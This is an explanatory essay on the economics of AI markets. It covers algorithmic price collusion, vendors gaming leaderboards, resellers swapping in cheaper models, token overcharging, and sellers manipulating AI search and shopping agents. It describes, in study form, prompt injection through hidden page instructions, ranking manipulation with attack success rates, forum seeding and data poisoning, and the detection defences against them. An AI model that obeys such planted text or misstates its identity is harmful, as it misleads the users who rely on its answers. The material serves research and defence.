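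Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests the software weakened competition, because if it had raised margins by forecasting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. Assad and colleagues inferred from changes in pricing which stations used the software, so they may have misclassified some.

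Recent research has paid more attention to why prices stay high. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that the algorithms may explore too little. Suppose a seller in the example tries a price of 3.75 in a round when its rival happens to be testing a price of 2. The seller earns only 16.9 and may never try 3.75 again, even though that price would usually pay well and there is no threat of retaliation. When Abada and Lambin forced the algorithms to explore more, prices moved towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar learning trap among simulated traders, where the algorithms learned to avoid aggressive trading after random losses.

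A seller can't tell from its own performance measures whether high prices are a mistake. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes a common measure of regret that compares a seller's revenue with what it would have earned by responding optimally to its competitors' actual prices. When a seller and its rival both charge 5, the seller has a regret of 3.1 in every round by this measure, even though both earn more than they would under competition. Like external regret, the measure takes the rival's behaviour as given.

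Prices alone aren't proof of collusion either. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* considers advertising auctions in which winners pay their own bids and bidding algorithms keep the seller's revenue low. Bidders who maximize their return on each dollar spent would produce the same low revenue without colluding. An investigator would learn more by testing how an algorithm reacts when a rival changes its price. If prices are high only because the algorithms explore too little, requiring more exploration should lower them, but sellers who profit from the high prices have little reason to explore more on their own.

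## Buyers who cannot check the AI they pay for

Organisations that pay for AI services know less about what they are buying than the provider does, just as a company that buys homes knows less about each house than the owner does. The provider knows which model it runs and what each answer costs to produce, while the customer usually sees only the answers and the bill.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof took the example of used cars, where the bad ones are called lemons, to show what such a gap in knowledge can do to a market. Suppose half the vendors of a customer-support assistant sell a good one and half sell a poor one. Each day, the good one solves 100 queries and costs £80 to run, while the poor one solves 40 and costs £30. Each solved query is worth £1 to the buyer, so vendors could sell both at a profit if buyers could tell them apart.

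If buyers can't tell good assistants from poor ones, they will pay at most the average value, £70. Good vendors can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only poor assistants remain and pay no more than £40. Good vendors can stay only if they make up at least two thirds of the market, because the average value is then at least £80.

An AI provider can lower the quality of its service after the sale, whereas a used car's condition is fixed by then. Economists call this problem moral hazard. At a flat fee of £90 a day, a vendor makes a profit of £10 by running the good assistant and £60 by secretly running the poor one.

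### The buyer and the user

The organisation that chooses a model often isn't the one that suffers from its mistakes. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Canva, a design service that builds other companies' models into its product, so its users never pick the model.

Suppose a council can save £10,000 a year with a cheaper assistant that gets one more query in every hundred wrong. With 200,000 queries a year, residents receive 2,000 more wrong answers. If each costs a resident £10 in wasted time or missed payments, residents lose £20,000 a year, but the council's accounts show only the saving. A council that compares vendors by price and benchmark scores might never find out about the residents' loss.

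### Tuning a model to the scores buyers read

Benchmark scores are also open to Goodhart's law, since vendors know that buyers read them. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons and found that the organisers let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4.

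Picking the highest score exaggerates quality even when all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the better of two identical models will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error, so luck alone can move a model several places.

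Vendors can also train their models on questions like those used on the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. The experiment did not measure how much of any vendor's published score comes from such training.

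Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Buyers can't detect the practice from the leaderboard, because it doesn't show the withheld scores. Singh and colleagues add that the ranked version wasn't guaranteed to be the one customers could buy.

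### Serving a cheaper model than the one named

A provider can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, an older one or a compressed copy of the model the customer paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers could detect these substitutions. Asking a model its name didn't help, since a hidden instruction could make it give a different one. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style was right only about half the time at telling original models from compressed copies, which is no better than guessing.

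Compressing a model may reduce its quality only slightly. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. But the customer still pays full price while the provider keeps the saving, and the loss on particular tasks can be larger than the average.

Most of the evidence of substitution in practice concerns resellers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. They trained software to recognise each model from its reasoning, errors and formatting. The software identified 97% of answers bought directly from OpenAI as GPT-5. For answers that gateways sold as GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%.

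Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers of access to AI models, which often serve customers in countries where the developers don't sell. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three between September and December 2025. Of the 24 model offerings they checked, 11 failed an identity test. Two of the three services sold a model labeled "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of a small open model. In a trial with known models, the identity test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

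A service could pass the test and still perform poorly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. Price had no detectable link to lost accuracy. A comparison of only 24 offerings could have missed a modest link, but the result fits a lemons market, in which a high price doesn't prove high quality.

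Detection has improved for open models, whose weights (the numbers that define the model) anyone can download. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs the named model and scores how unlikely it would be to write each of the provider's answers. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift and counts the answers that still look out of place.

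The researchers simulated providers that swapped 10% of answers. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method had at least a 69% chance of catching them in 13 of 16 test settings. Two earlier methods, including a version of the test proposed in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), caught none in the settings where the researchers compared them. The new method rarely flagged 26 services the researchers had classed as honest, so substitution is probably not universal.

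The method has two important gaps. One deployment that ran the previous release of the named model was almost undetectable in long answers, and replacing a model with its predecessor is an obvious way to cheat. The method also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it to check closed models such as GPT or Claude.

### Charging for more tokens

Most providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces as a unit. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, describe a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

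Competition can make this worse. A provider that advertises a price per token 20% below its rival's but reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer and attracts customers who compare advertised prices.

One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that customers can challenge implausible ways of splitting text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the most profitable plausible split is NP-hard, but they also found profitable splits with a simple shortcut. With a small Llama model, a provider could use it to overcharge by up to 11.2% under loose sampling settings and by 0.28% under the strictest ones they tried. They showed this in a laboratory and did not accuse any provider of doing it.

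They propose charging by the character instead. The incentive disappears only if a text costs the same however it is split into tokens. Any text can be split into single characters, so its price must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn the same on average. It would earn less than before on text that needs more tokens per character.

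This would not help with reasoning that providers charge for but don't show, because customers can't count hidden characters. Audits of hidden tokens exist, but *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that providers can evade several of them.

Charging by the character also wouldn't stop a provider from making answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways to lengthen answers, such as adding a hidden instruction to give more detail. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

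Chen and colleagues' audit asks each question twice, once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. The request makes an honest service's answer much longer, but has less effect on a service that already pads its answers. The audit flagged 7 of 15 services that resell GPT models. Chen and colleagues treat this as a warning sign rather than proof, since nobody outside the services knows how they were set up. In tests on open models, the audit wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services on average, but 7% in one setting where the provider had added a harmless instruction to be helpful.

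In the clearest cases of overcharging in practice, gateways simply billed more than their own published prices and token counts came to. Lin and colleagues checked ten gateways' bills for GPT-4o this way. Eight matched, one was 7.6% too high and one was 62.8% too high. Any customer who keeps records can make the same check.

### Tests and contracts

A buyer can protect itself against models tuned to benchmarks by testing them on its own cases, which vendors haven't seen. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise a test and switch to a better model than the one it normally serves, which is harder to do when the cases look like ordinary requests. The buyer needs to repeat the test after signing, because the provider may change the model, and include some new cases, because the provider has now seen the old ones.

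A small test can mislead a buyer about which of two models is better. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 84%, a test with 200 cases has a standard error of nearly 4 points on the difference, about as large as the difference. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the buyer needs about 1,400 cases for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A small firm may not have that many cases with known answers, but it can still use a smaller test to catch large failures like those on the medical exam questions.

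When a buyer needs a particular model, buying directly from its developer removes a reseller's opportunity to substitute another. Another option is hardware that certifies which model ran. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced the number of tokens a busy server produced per second by less than 3%. But providers have to adopt the hardware, customers have to trust the chip maker, and the certificate doesn't show whether the model is good at the buyer's task.

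Payment by result avoids the need to know which model ran. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Saig and colleagues to use it against substitution. The support assistant shows how it works:

| Payment | Vendor's daily profit, good assistant | Vendor's daily profit, poor assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £90 | £10 | £60 |
| £0.90 per solved query | £10 | £6 |
| £0.80 per solved query | £0 | £2 |
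| Flat fee of £90, with £1 back for each query short of 100 | £10 | £0 |

The vendor makes more profit with the good assistant at £0.90 per solved query but with the poor one at £0.80, so a buyer who bargains too hard gets worse service. The buyer also has to measure success in a way the vendor can't easily game. A vendor paid for each closed query has reason to close queries it hasn't solved, so the contract might withhold payment when a customer comes back with the same problem.

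The last row describes a warranty. It works as a signal in Spence's sense, because it costs the vendor of a poor assistant £60 a day and the vendor of a good one nothing. But a warranty protects the buyer only if the company behind it will honour it. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 unofficial resellers were run by individuals without a transparent identity, and that four had closed by the time the paper was written.

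These contracts protect the buyer, but they protect users only if the buyer has to pay for users' losses. If the council had to compensate residents for wrong answers, the £20,000 would appear in its own accounts and the cheaper assistant would no longer look like a saving. Liability works less well when each loss is small, because few residents will pursue a claim for £10. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question which legal rules should apply to AI agents that act on their own.

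### When a better model leaves users worse off

Competition between providers can harm users even when everyone can see how good each model is. Wei and colleagues study a market in which platforms choose models and users choose platforms. In one of their examples, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. Models 1 and 2 below have the scores they use, and the scores for model 3 are chosen to reproduce their result:

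| Model | Quality for group A | Quality for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 (new) | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Before model 3 is available, one platform uses model 1 and attracts group A, and the other uses model 2 and attracts group B. Users receive an average quality of 0.85. Model 3 has the highest average score of the three, and the first platform switches to it because it serves group A slightly better than model 1 does.

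The second platform could keep group B by staying with model 2. A platform's payoff in this market is its share of users multiplied by the quality they get, so its payoff is 0.40 if it stays. If it also switches to model 3, it gets half of both groups and a payoff of 0.42. Both platforms therefore end up with model 3, and average quality falls to 0.84. Group A gains 0.01 and group B loses 0.03.

Wei and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Jagadeesan and colleagues, which found that more accurate classifiers can lower total welfare when their providers compete. These results show that such losses are possible but don't establish that they are common, and the example leaves out prices. An organisation that serves both groups itself could avoid the loss by licensing models 2 and 3 and using each for the group it suits. This would raise average quality to 0.855, but whether it is worthwhile depends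 on the cost of a second licence.

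## Sellers who write for AI search and shopping agents

AI companies tune their models to leaderboards because buyers consult these rankings. Sellers of ordinary goods now do something similar, because more people are asking AI assistants what to buy. The assistants' answers depend largely on web pages, many of which are written by the businesses that want to be recommended.

### From web page to recommendation

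An AI search or shopping tool usually works in two stages. First, a fast search system picks a short list of pages or products, often about ten. Then a language model reads the text of each one alongside the user's request and writes an answer that ranks or recommends some of them. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) calls the first stage retrieval and the second re-ranking.

The second stage gives sellers a new reason to edit their product descriptions. A language model reads ten descriptions in full, which few shoppers do, and changes in wording can alter how it ranks them. A rewrite costs almost nothing, so even a small expected gain makes it worthwhile. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for editing content so that AI search tools and assistants cite or recommend it.

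Some of this text is meant only for the model, such as instructions, hidden from human visitors, to put the product first. These can work because a language model receives the platform's instructions and the page's contents as one stream of text, and may follow the seller's commands. A platform can counter hidden text fairly easily by deleting whatever a human visitor wouldn't see. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* that planted instructions are often easy to detect because they don't fit the surrounding text.

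Good writing can't help a page that the search stage misses. The order of the retrieved products also matters. When Jin and colleagues gave four models ten products each, the models largely kept the order they were given, and the last product almost never reached the top five. ChatGPT may also select brands before it searches. *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often* (Rijo, 2026) describes a small sample in which 21 of 27 first search queries contained brands the user hadn't typed. Those brands appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands from the retrieved pages. Well-known brands would probably do well anyway, so the gap overstates the effect of the query. Still, rewriting its pages won't quickly add a new company to the brands a model has already learned.

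### What competing for first place does to products

Suppose first place in an assistant's recommendations is worth £900 a month, and two equally capable sellers want it. The seller with the higher score wins, but both pay for their efforts, win or lose. Economists call this an all-pay contest. Neither seller can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would spend a pound more. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random between £0 and £900. Spending £x then wins with probability x/900, so expected profit is zero at every amount.

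The two sellers each spend £450 on average, so together they spend the full £900 that first place is worth. With ten sellers the average total is still £900, but the winner's average spending falls from £600 to about £474. More competition therefore doesn't mean a better winner, even if all the money goes on quality.

How sellers spend their money depends on the ranker. If £100 of better materials raises a product's score by two points and £100 of copywriting raises it by three, sellers will spend on copywriting and buyers will get the same products as before. If the ranker gives enough weight to independent test results, materials become the better investment. Students in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example made the same comparison when choosing whether to study or cheat.

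Sellers offer more variety when the ranker matches results to each shopper's request, but only if there are enough sellers. Suppose 60 of every 100 shoppers prefer a sturdy rucksack and 40 a light one, each seller can make only one kind, and shoppers buy whatever is available if they can't get their favourite. If the ranker puts sturdy rucksacks first for everyone, sellers have no reason to make light ones. If it matches results to each request, two sellers will still both make sturdy ones, since each gets 50 customers and would get only 40 by switching. A third seller gains by making light ones, because it gets 40 customers instead of the 33 or so it would get if all three made sturdy ones.

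Real sellers differ in ability and don't calculate so precisely, and Bagga and colleagues leave open whether widespread GEO would become an arms race or settle down. But assistants that know little about the shopper seem to concentrate demand. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to choose a good product for a typical person, and some brands of stapler never sold.

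### What rewriting a listing achieves

Bagga and colleagues tested whether rewriting a product listing changes how language models rank it. They collected 13,746 shopping requests, based on posts to a Reddit forum about durable goods, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 test requests, a language model rewrote one listing without seeing the request. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten products before and after the rewrite.

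The results depended on which model rewrote the description. When asked only for a description that would rank higher, GPT-5 wrote versions that moved products up by 0.56 places on average, while those of the older GPT-4o-mini moved them down by 0.36. An instruction to write like an advertisement lowered a product by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranker.

The researchers then had a language model revise 15 different rewriting instructions over many rounds, using the rankings as feedback. The instructions grew more alike, coming to recommend keeping to the facts, using the words buyers are likely to use and setting out details so that products are easy to compare. Three volunteers rated how faithful 100 descriptions written with one of these instructions were to the original listings, giving an average score of 91 out of 100. The gains in ranking were modest, with none of the revised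 instructions moving products up by as much as one place on average.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods that ranged from plain rewriting to deliberate manipulation. Each of 729 products and pages took a turn as the one to promote. The main ranker, a small open Llama model, saw every list in ten random orders. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the longest possible climb:

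normalised rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1)

| Method | What the seller needs | Gain | Equivalent in a list of ten | Products moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text computed from the ranker's internal weights | A copy of the model | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.1 to 0.3 places | 0% to 10% |
| Rewriting in one style (best six styles) | No access | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.7 to 1.1 places | 9% to 22% |
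| Repeated trial and error against the ranker | Permission to send queries | 0.18 | 1.6 places | 22% to 24% |

Computed text did poorly partly because the researchers optimised it without knowing what instructions the platform would give the ranker. Keeping those instructions secret may help against this method, but it doesn't stop a seller who can test wordings on the live system.

Measured gains also depend heavily on how researchers test. Nimase and colleagues rescored texts that had gained 0.25 under the evaluation program released with one method. Under their own program, the gain fell to 0.05. The two programs formatted the list and worded the request differently, and only the new one took the median over several product orders. Jin and colleagues report that text imitating a shopper's reasoning or a customer review moved the last of ten products to first place about 80% of the time.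 In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the same method with GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, and it succeeded 33% of the time with reasoning and 56% with reviews. A seller can learn little from a GEO agency's success rate without knowing how the agency measured it.

The benchmarks give conflicting results even on whether a confident tone helps. Rewriting descriptions in an authoritative style raised products by 0.4 to 0.9 places on the language models that Nimase and colleagues tested. A similar instruction lowered products on all five rankers that Bagga and colleagues tested, including by 1.4 places on GPT-5. Bagga and colleagues used newer rankers and longer requests, and instructed the rankers to look out for misleading descriptions. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

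### What shopping agents respond to

Unlike a search tool, a shopping agent makes the purchase itself. Allouah and colleagues tested three shopping agents on a mock shop page that listed eight products. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, so differences in what the agents bought must come from those changes.

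They summarised the choices with a standard statistical model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's appeal. A price cut offsets a "sponsored" label when the two effects cancel:

price cut = 1 − exp(−β_label / β_price)

Here β_label is the effect of the label and β_price is the effect of the logarithm of the price. Both are negative. The second and third columns below are for a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen, and the price cuts are calculated from the published estimates. The last column gives the average gain in market share from rewriting one description.

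| Agent | Chance with "sponsored" label | Chance with "overall pick" label | Price cut that offsets "sponsored" | Gain from one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 8% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 14% | 5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 11% | 4.8 points |

With GPT-4.1, a seller of a $20 lamp would therefore have to cut the price to about $17.15 to make up for the label. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label's effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Advertising may still pay, because the fee can buy a better position. For both models, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much as halving the price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

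In the rewriting test, a language model received the page and every product's sales, then rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The agents made 200 purchases before the change and 200 after it. The change had no statistically significant effect in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and agent, but the gains in the other six were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. The added sales came from rivals who hadn't rewritten their descriptions, so the gains would probably shrink if those rivals did the same.

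Agents may also reward speed. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which AI agents buy meals and building work from other AI agents. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents could contact 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who values a meal at $24 and pays $10 gains $14, but loses $10 if the restaurant lacks the parking they asked for.

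GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches. But every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. In the contest above, businesses would then spend their £900 on replying faster.

Newer models follow instructions better, but they aren't reliably better shoppers. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, recent models almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. Yet when one product had a slightly higher rating than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. In Magentic Marketplace, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with the newer GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have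 worsened its result.

A November 2026 test points to large differences between models. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models on 6,156 shopping trips that included an obviously fake offer. Only Claude Opus never bought it. Sellers also can't count on a model's preferences staying the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of Allouah and colleagues' page to the top row.

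### Paid articles and seeded forums

Sellers can also post praise on other people's websites. AI search tools draw heavily on forums and similar sites where anyone can post. Cornell researchers found that AI research agents cited such sites in roughly half of all queries, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

In spring 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products had been secretly filling the forum with posts for chatbots to pick up (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban also stops members with honest questions about peptides from starting a discussion.

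Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how easily such posts appear in AI search answers. They invented a concept, wrote about it on sites that AI search tools often cite, and monitored ten tools. Eight cited the posts within seven days. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. One article on an often-cited site had more effect than 20 posts elsewhere, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations within a week. Most of the often-cited sites they checked were easy for a newcomer to join and post on.

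An invented concept is easy to get cited because nobody else has written about it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that most posts on other topics didn't get cited. A fake brand in a crowded market should be harder to promote, but Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

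Agencies sell writing for AI search as a service. Liu and colleagues paid one agency $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The agency published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and one AI search tool cited its work within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such orders succeed.

The best evidence on scale comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from an agency, then used the accounts that published them to find others promoting the same clients. They analysed 1,985 accounts with about 466,000 promotional articles on three platforms. The accounts pose as news outlets or experts, but those on Bilibili, one of the platforms, have a median of nine followers. Nearly all the lesser-known clients sell ordinary goods and services. By 2025, more than half of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili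 accounts were ranked lists, which answer the kind of question a shopper would ask an assistant.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants which products to buy in categories the network targets. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, while the higher one includes any page that names the client, some of which will be genuine coverage. On eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. The clients might have appeared in some of those answers anyway. The influence is easier to see in one answer from Baidu's assistant, which described a "one king and four queens" ranking of road-bike makers with a client as king. Of the 98 references behind that answer, 51 had the brand or the ranking in their titles.

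Chinese regulators treat undisclosed promotion of this kind as a consumer-protection problem. In March 2026, a national television programme showed a generative engine optimization (GEO) service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. China's internet regulator then launched a campaign against misuse of AI and classed malicious GEO as a form of data poisoning.

### Better information or corrupted advice

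Bagga and colleagues argue that GEO can reward sellers for improving their content. Suppose a bootmaker adds that its boots come in wide fittings. An assistant can now recommend them to people with wide feet, although the boots are no better, so this isn't improvement in the sense used for students and borrowers. The poor results for advertising copy also support the argument. So does an experiment in which a language model refined three manipulative writing instructions to rank well without arousing suspicion, because the instructions drifted towards careful, factual prose.

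That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranker judged only the text and could not test the products, so a false claim in a neutral tone could pass, and a seller who wants to deceive would learn to write that way. Bagga and colleagues did not measure purchases or satisfaction, and rankings alone can't show whether buyers benefit, because one product can move up only if another moves down. If every seller rewrites, the average gain in rank is zero, so rewriting has an overall benefit only if the new listings help people choose. A platform could test this by rewriting the descriptions of randomly chosen products and comparing their return rates and complaints with those of other products.

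The case against generative engine optimization (GEO) is much stronger for articles and posts that hide the seller's authorship than for honest edits to a product listing. Everyone knows that the seller wrote the listing, so an assistant can discount it. A forum post or buyer's guide is valuable because it seems to come from someone with nothing to sell. When sellers write those too, they make the evidence that an assistant would use to check their claims less reliable.

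### What defences catch and whom they hurt

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the ranker's instructions. Bagga and colleagues told their rankers to move manipulative descriptions down and list the questionable ones. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the 14 kinds of manipulation the researchers tested, and those descriptions fell in the rankings. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama flagged fewer.

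Platforms can also check each listing before ranking. Yu and colleagues had a language model score text for persuasive devices, such as running down named rivals or walking the reader towards a verdict, and moved high scorers to the bottom. On attacks that imitate reasoning or reviews, this detected 90% and 96% respectively and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. They also compared it with two blunter methods on a smaller set:

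| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest products pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Reword every listing neutrally | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cut every listing to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Move listings flagged as persuasive to the bottom | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which may have made the attacks easier to spot. However, a stronger model from the same family judged the text equally well. The researchers also have a commercial interest, because one of their listed affiliations, TopCited.ai, already uses the system.

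An error rate of 1.2% is low in a test, but in a large shop it would affect many honest sellers. If 100 of 10,000 listings are manipulated, the system would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 119 honest ones. More than half of the sellers it demotes would have done nothing wrong. The system records which device triggered each flag, so sellers can appeal a specific finding.

The system misses most text that doesn't make an argument. It flagged only about 2% of rewrites that merely sounded confident, 3% of those with made-up statistics and 1% of listings that claimed to suit every conceivable use. Most of these moved the rankings much less than the optimised arguments did. Nimase and colleagues' filter instead checked whether text was meant to influence a ranking system. It flagged 74% of rewrites with added statistics but only 10% of the authoritative ones, and its threshold wrongly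 flagged 6% of original descriptions. Combining it with a list of promotional words caught more manipulation but wrongly flagged 10% of original descriptions. A threshold set on four of their datasets flagged 43% of the honest descriptions in the fifth, so a platform has to calibrate a filter on its own products.

Filters of this kind will do little about paid articles that read like any other article. Tang and colleagues found their network through account behaviour, by looking for accounts that promote several clients, copy one another's titles or write about the same obscure brand within a day of each other. In a check against 72 hand-labelled accounts, about one in 13 of the accounts the method picked out didn't belong to the network. The method also picked out 51 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored articles, which a platform would do better to label than to ban.

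## Adversaries who weigh costs and gains

Agencies that plant articles for AI search tools will stop once the work no longer pays, and so will most spammers, fraudsters and thieves. Much research on attacks against machine learning instead assumes an opponent who wants the model to make as many mistakes as possible, of any kind. A deployer who prepares for that opponent has to guard against far more attacks, and usually gives up accuracy as a result.

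A spammer wants advertisements delivered and gains nothing when a filter blocks a wedding invitation. A spammer also won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that readers can't tell what it sells. The worst-case assumption fits spammers poorly because it supposes an opponent who wants the largest possible error and values both kinds of mistake equally. It does suit a saboteur, and it is the cautious choice when a deployer knows nothing about who might attack.

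### Filters that expect a spammer to stop

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game eleven years before Hardt and colleagues published theirs. The simulated spammer gains 20 units of utility for each message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added or swapped. The spammer looks for the changes that fool the filter with the smallest loss, and leaves the message as it is if that loss would exceed the gain.

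A standard spam filter compares how often a message's words appear in spam and in legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues' filter also assumes that spammers change as few words as possible to get through. It works out which spam messages they would have turned into the one it received, and raises its estimate of the chance of spam accordingly. A message that barely passes because of a few words much more common in legitimate mail becomes suspicious, because a spammer would stop making changes once the message passed.

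They tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, treating a blocked legitimate message as ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by standard filter | Spam missed by new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The standard filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing, so the new filter recovered everything the standard one had lost to added words. It also wrongly blocked no more than one legitimate message. But this spammer plans against the standard filter and doesn't know about the new one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's results swung between two levels without settling. Spammers padded their messages with innocent words, the filter stopped treating those words as innocent, spammers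 dropped them, and the filter began treating them as innocent again.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, assume instead that senders see the filter before they respond. In the version that worked best, senders minimise

average over messages of [ log(1 + e^z) + (ρ/2) × (size of change)² ]

Here z is the filter's score, which is high for suspected spam, and ρ sets the penalty for changing a message. Once z is well below zero, the first term almost vanishes, so further disguise brings almost no benefit. The same formula applies to legitimate senders, but they have little reason to change their messages. At the lowest penalty tested, the model predicted about 32 word changes in each spam message and three in each legitimate one.

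The researchers also built a worst-case filter, designed for an opponent who gains whatever the filter loses. They trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on later mail from four collections, some of which spanned several years. The filter designed for self-interested senders did significantly better than the worst-case filter in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in nine. The worst-case filter still beat ordinary logistic regression 29 times and never lost to it, so accounting for an opponent helped even when the assumptions about that opponent were wrong.

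This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real spammers wrote the later messages, though they were responding to the filters in use at the time, not the ones tested. The advantage of all the game-based filters shrank with more training data, and a large email provider has far more than 400 messages.

Designing the filter on the assumption that senders would see it first made little difference. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies games in which both sides move at once. In the 2011 test, a filter based on such a game won 14 comparisons against the best filter and lost 16.

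### Defending only what an attacker wants

The usual defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. At each step, the program makes whatever small changes to the training images cause the most mistakes, and the model learns to classify the altered images. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, point out that no one would gain from many of those mistakes. An employee who tries to fool a face recognition system at work wants to be identified as someone with higher security clearance, not lower.

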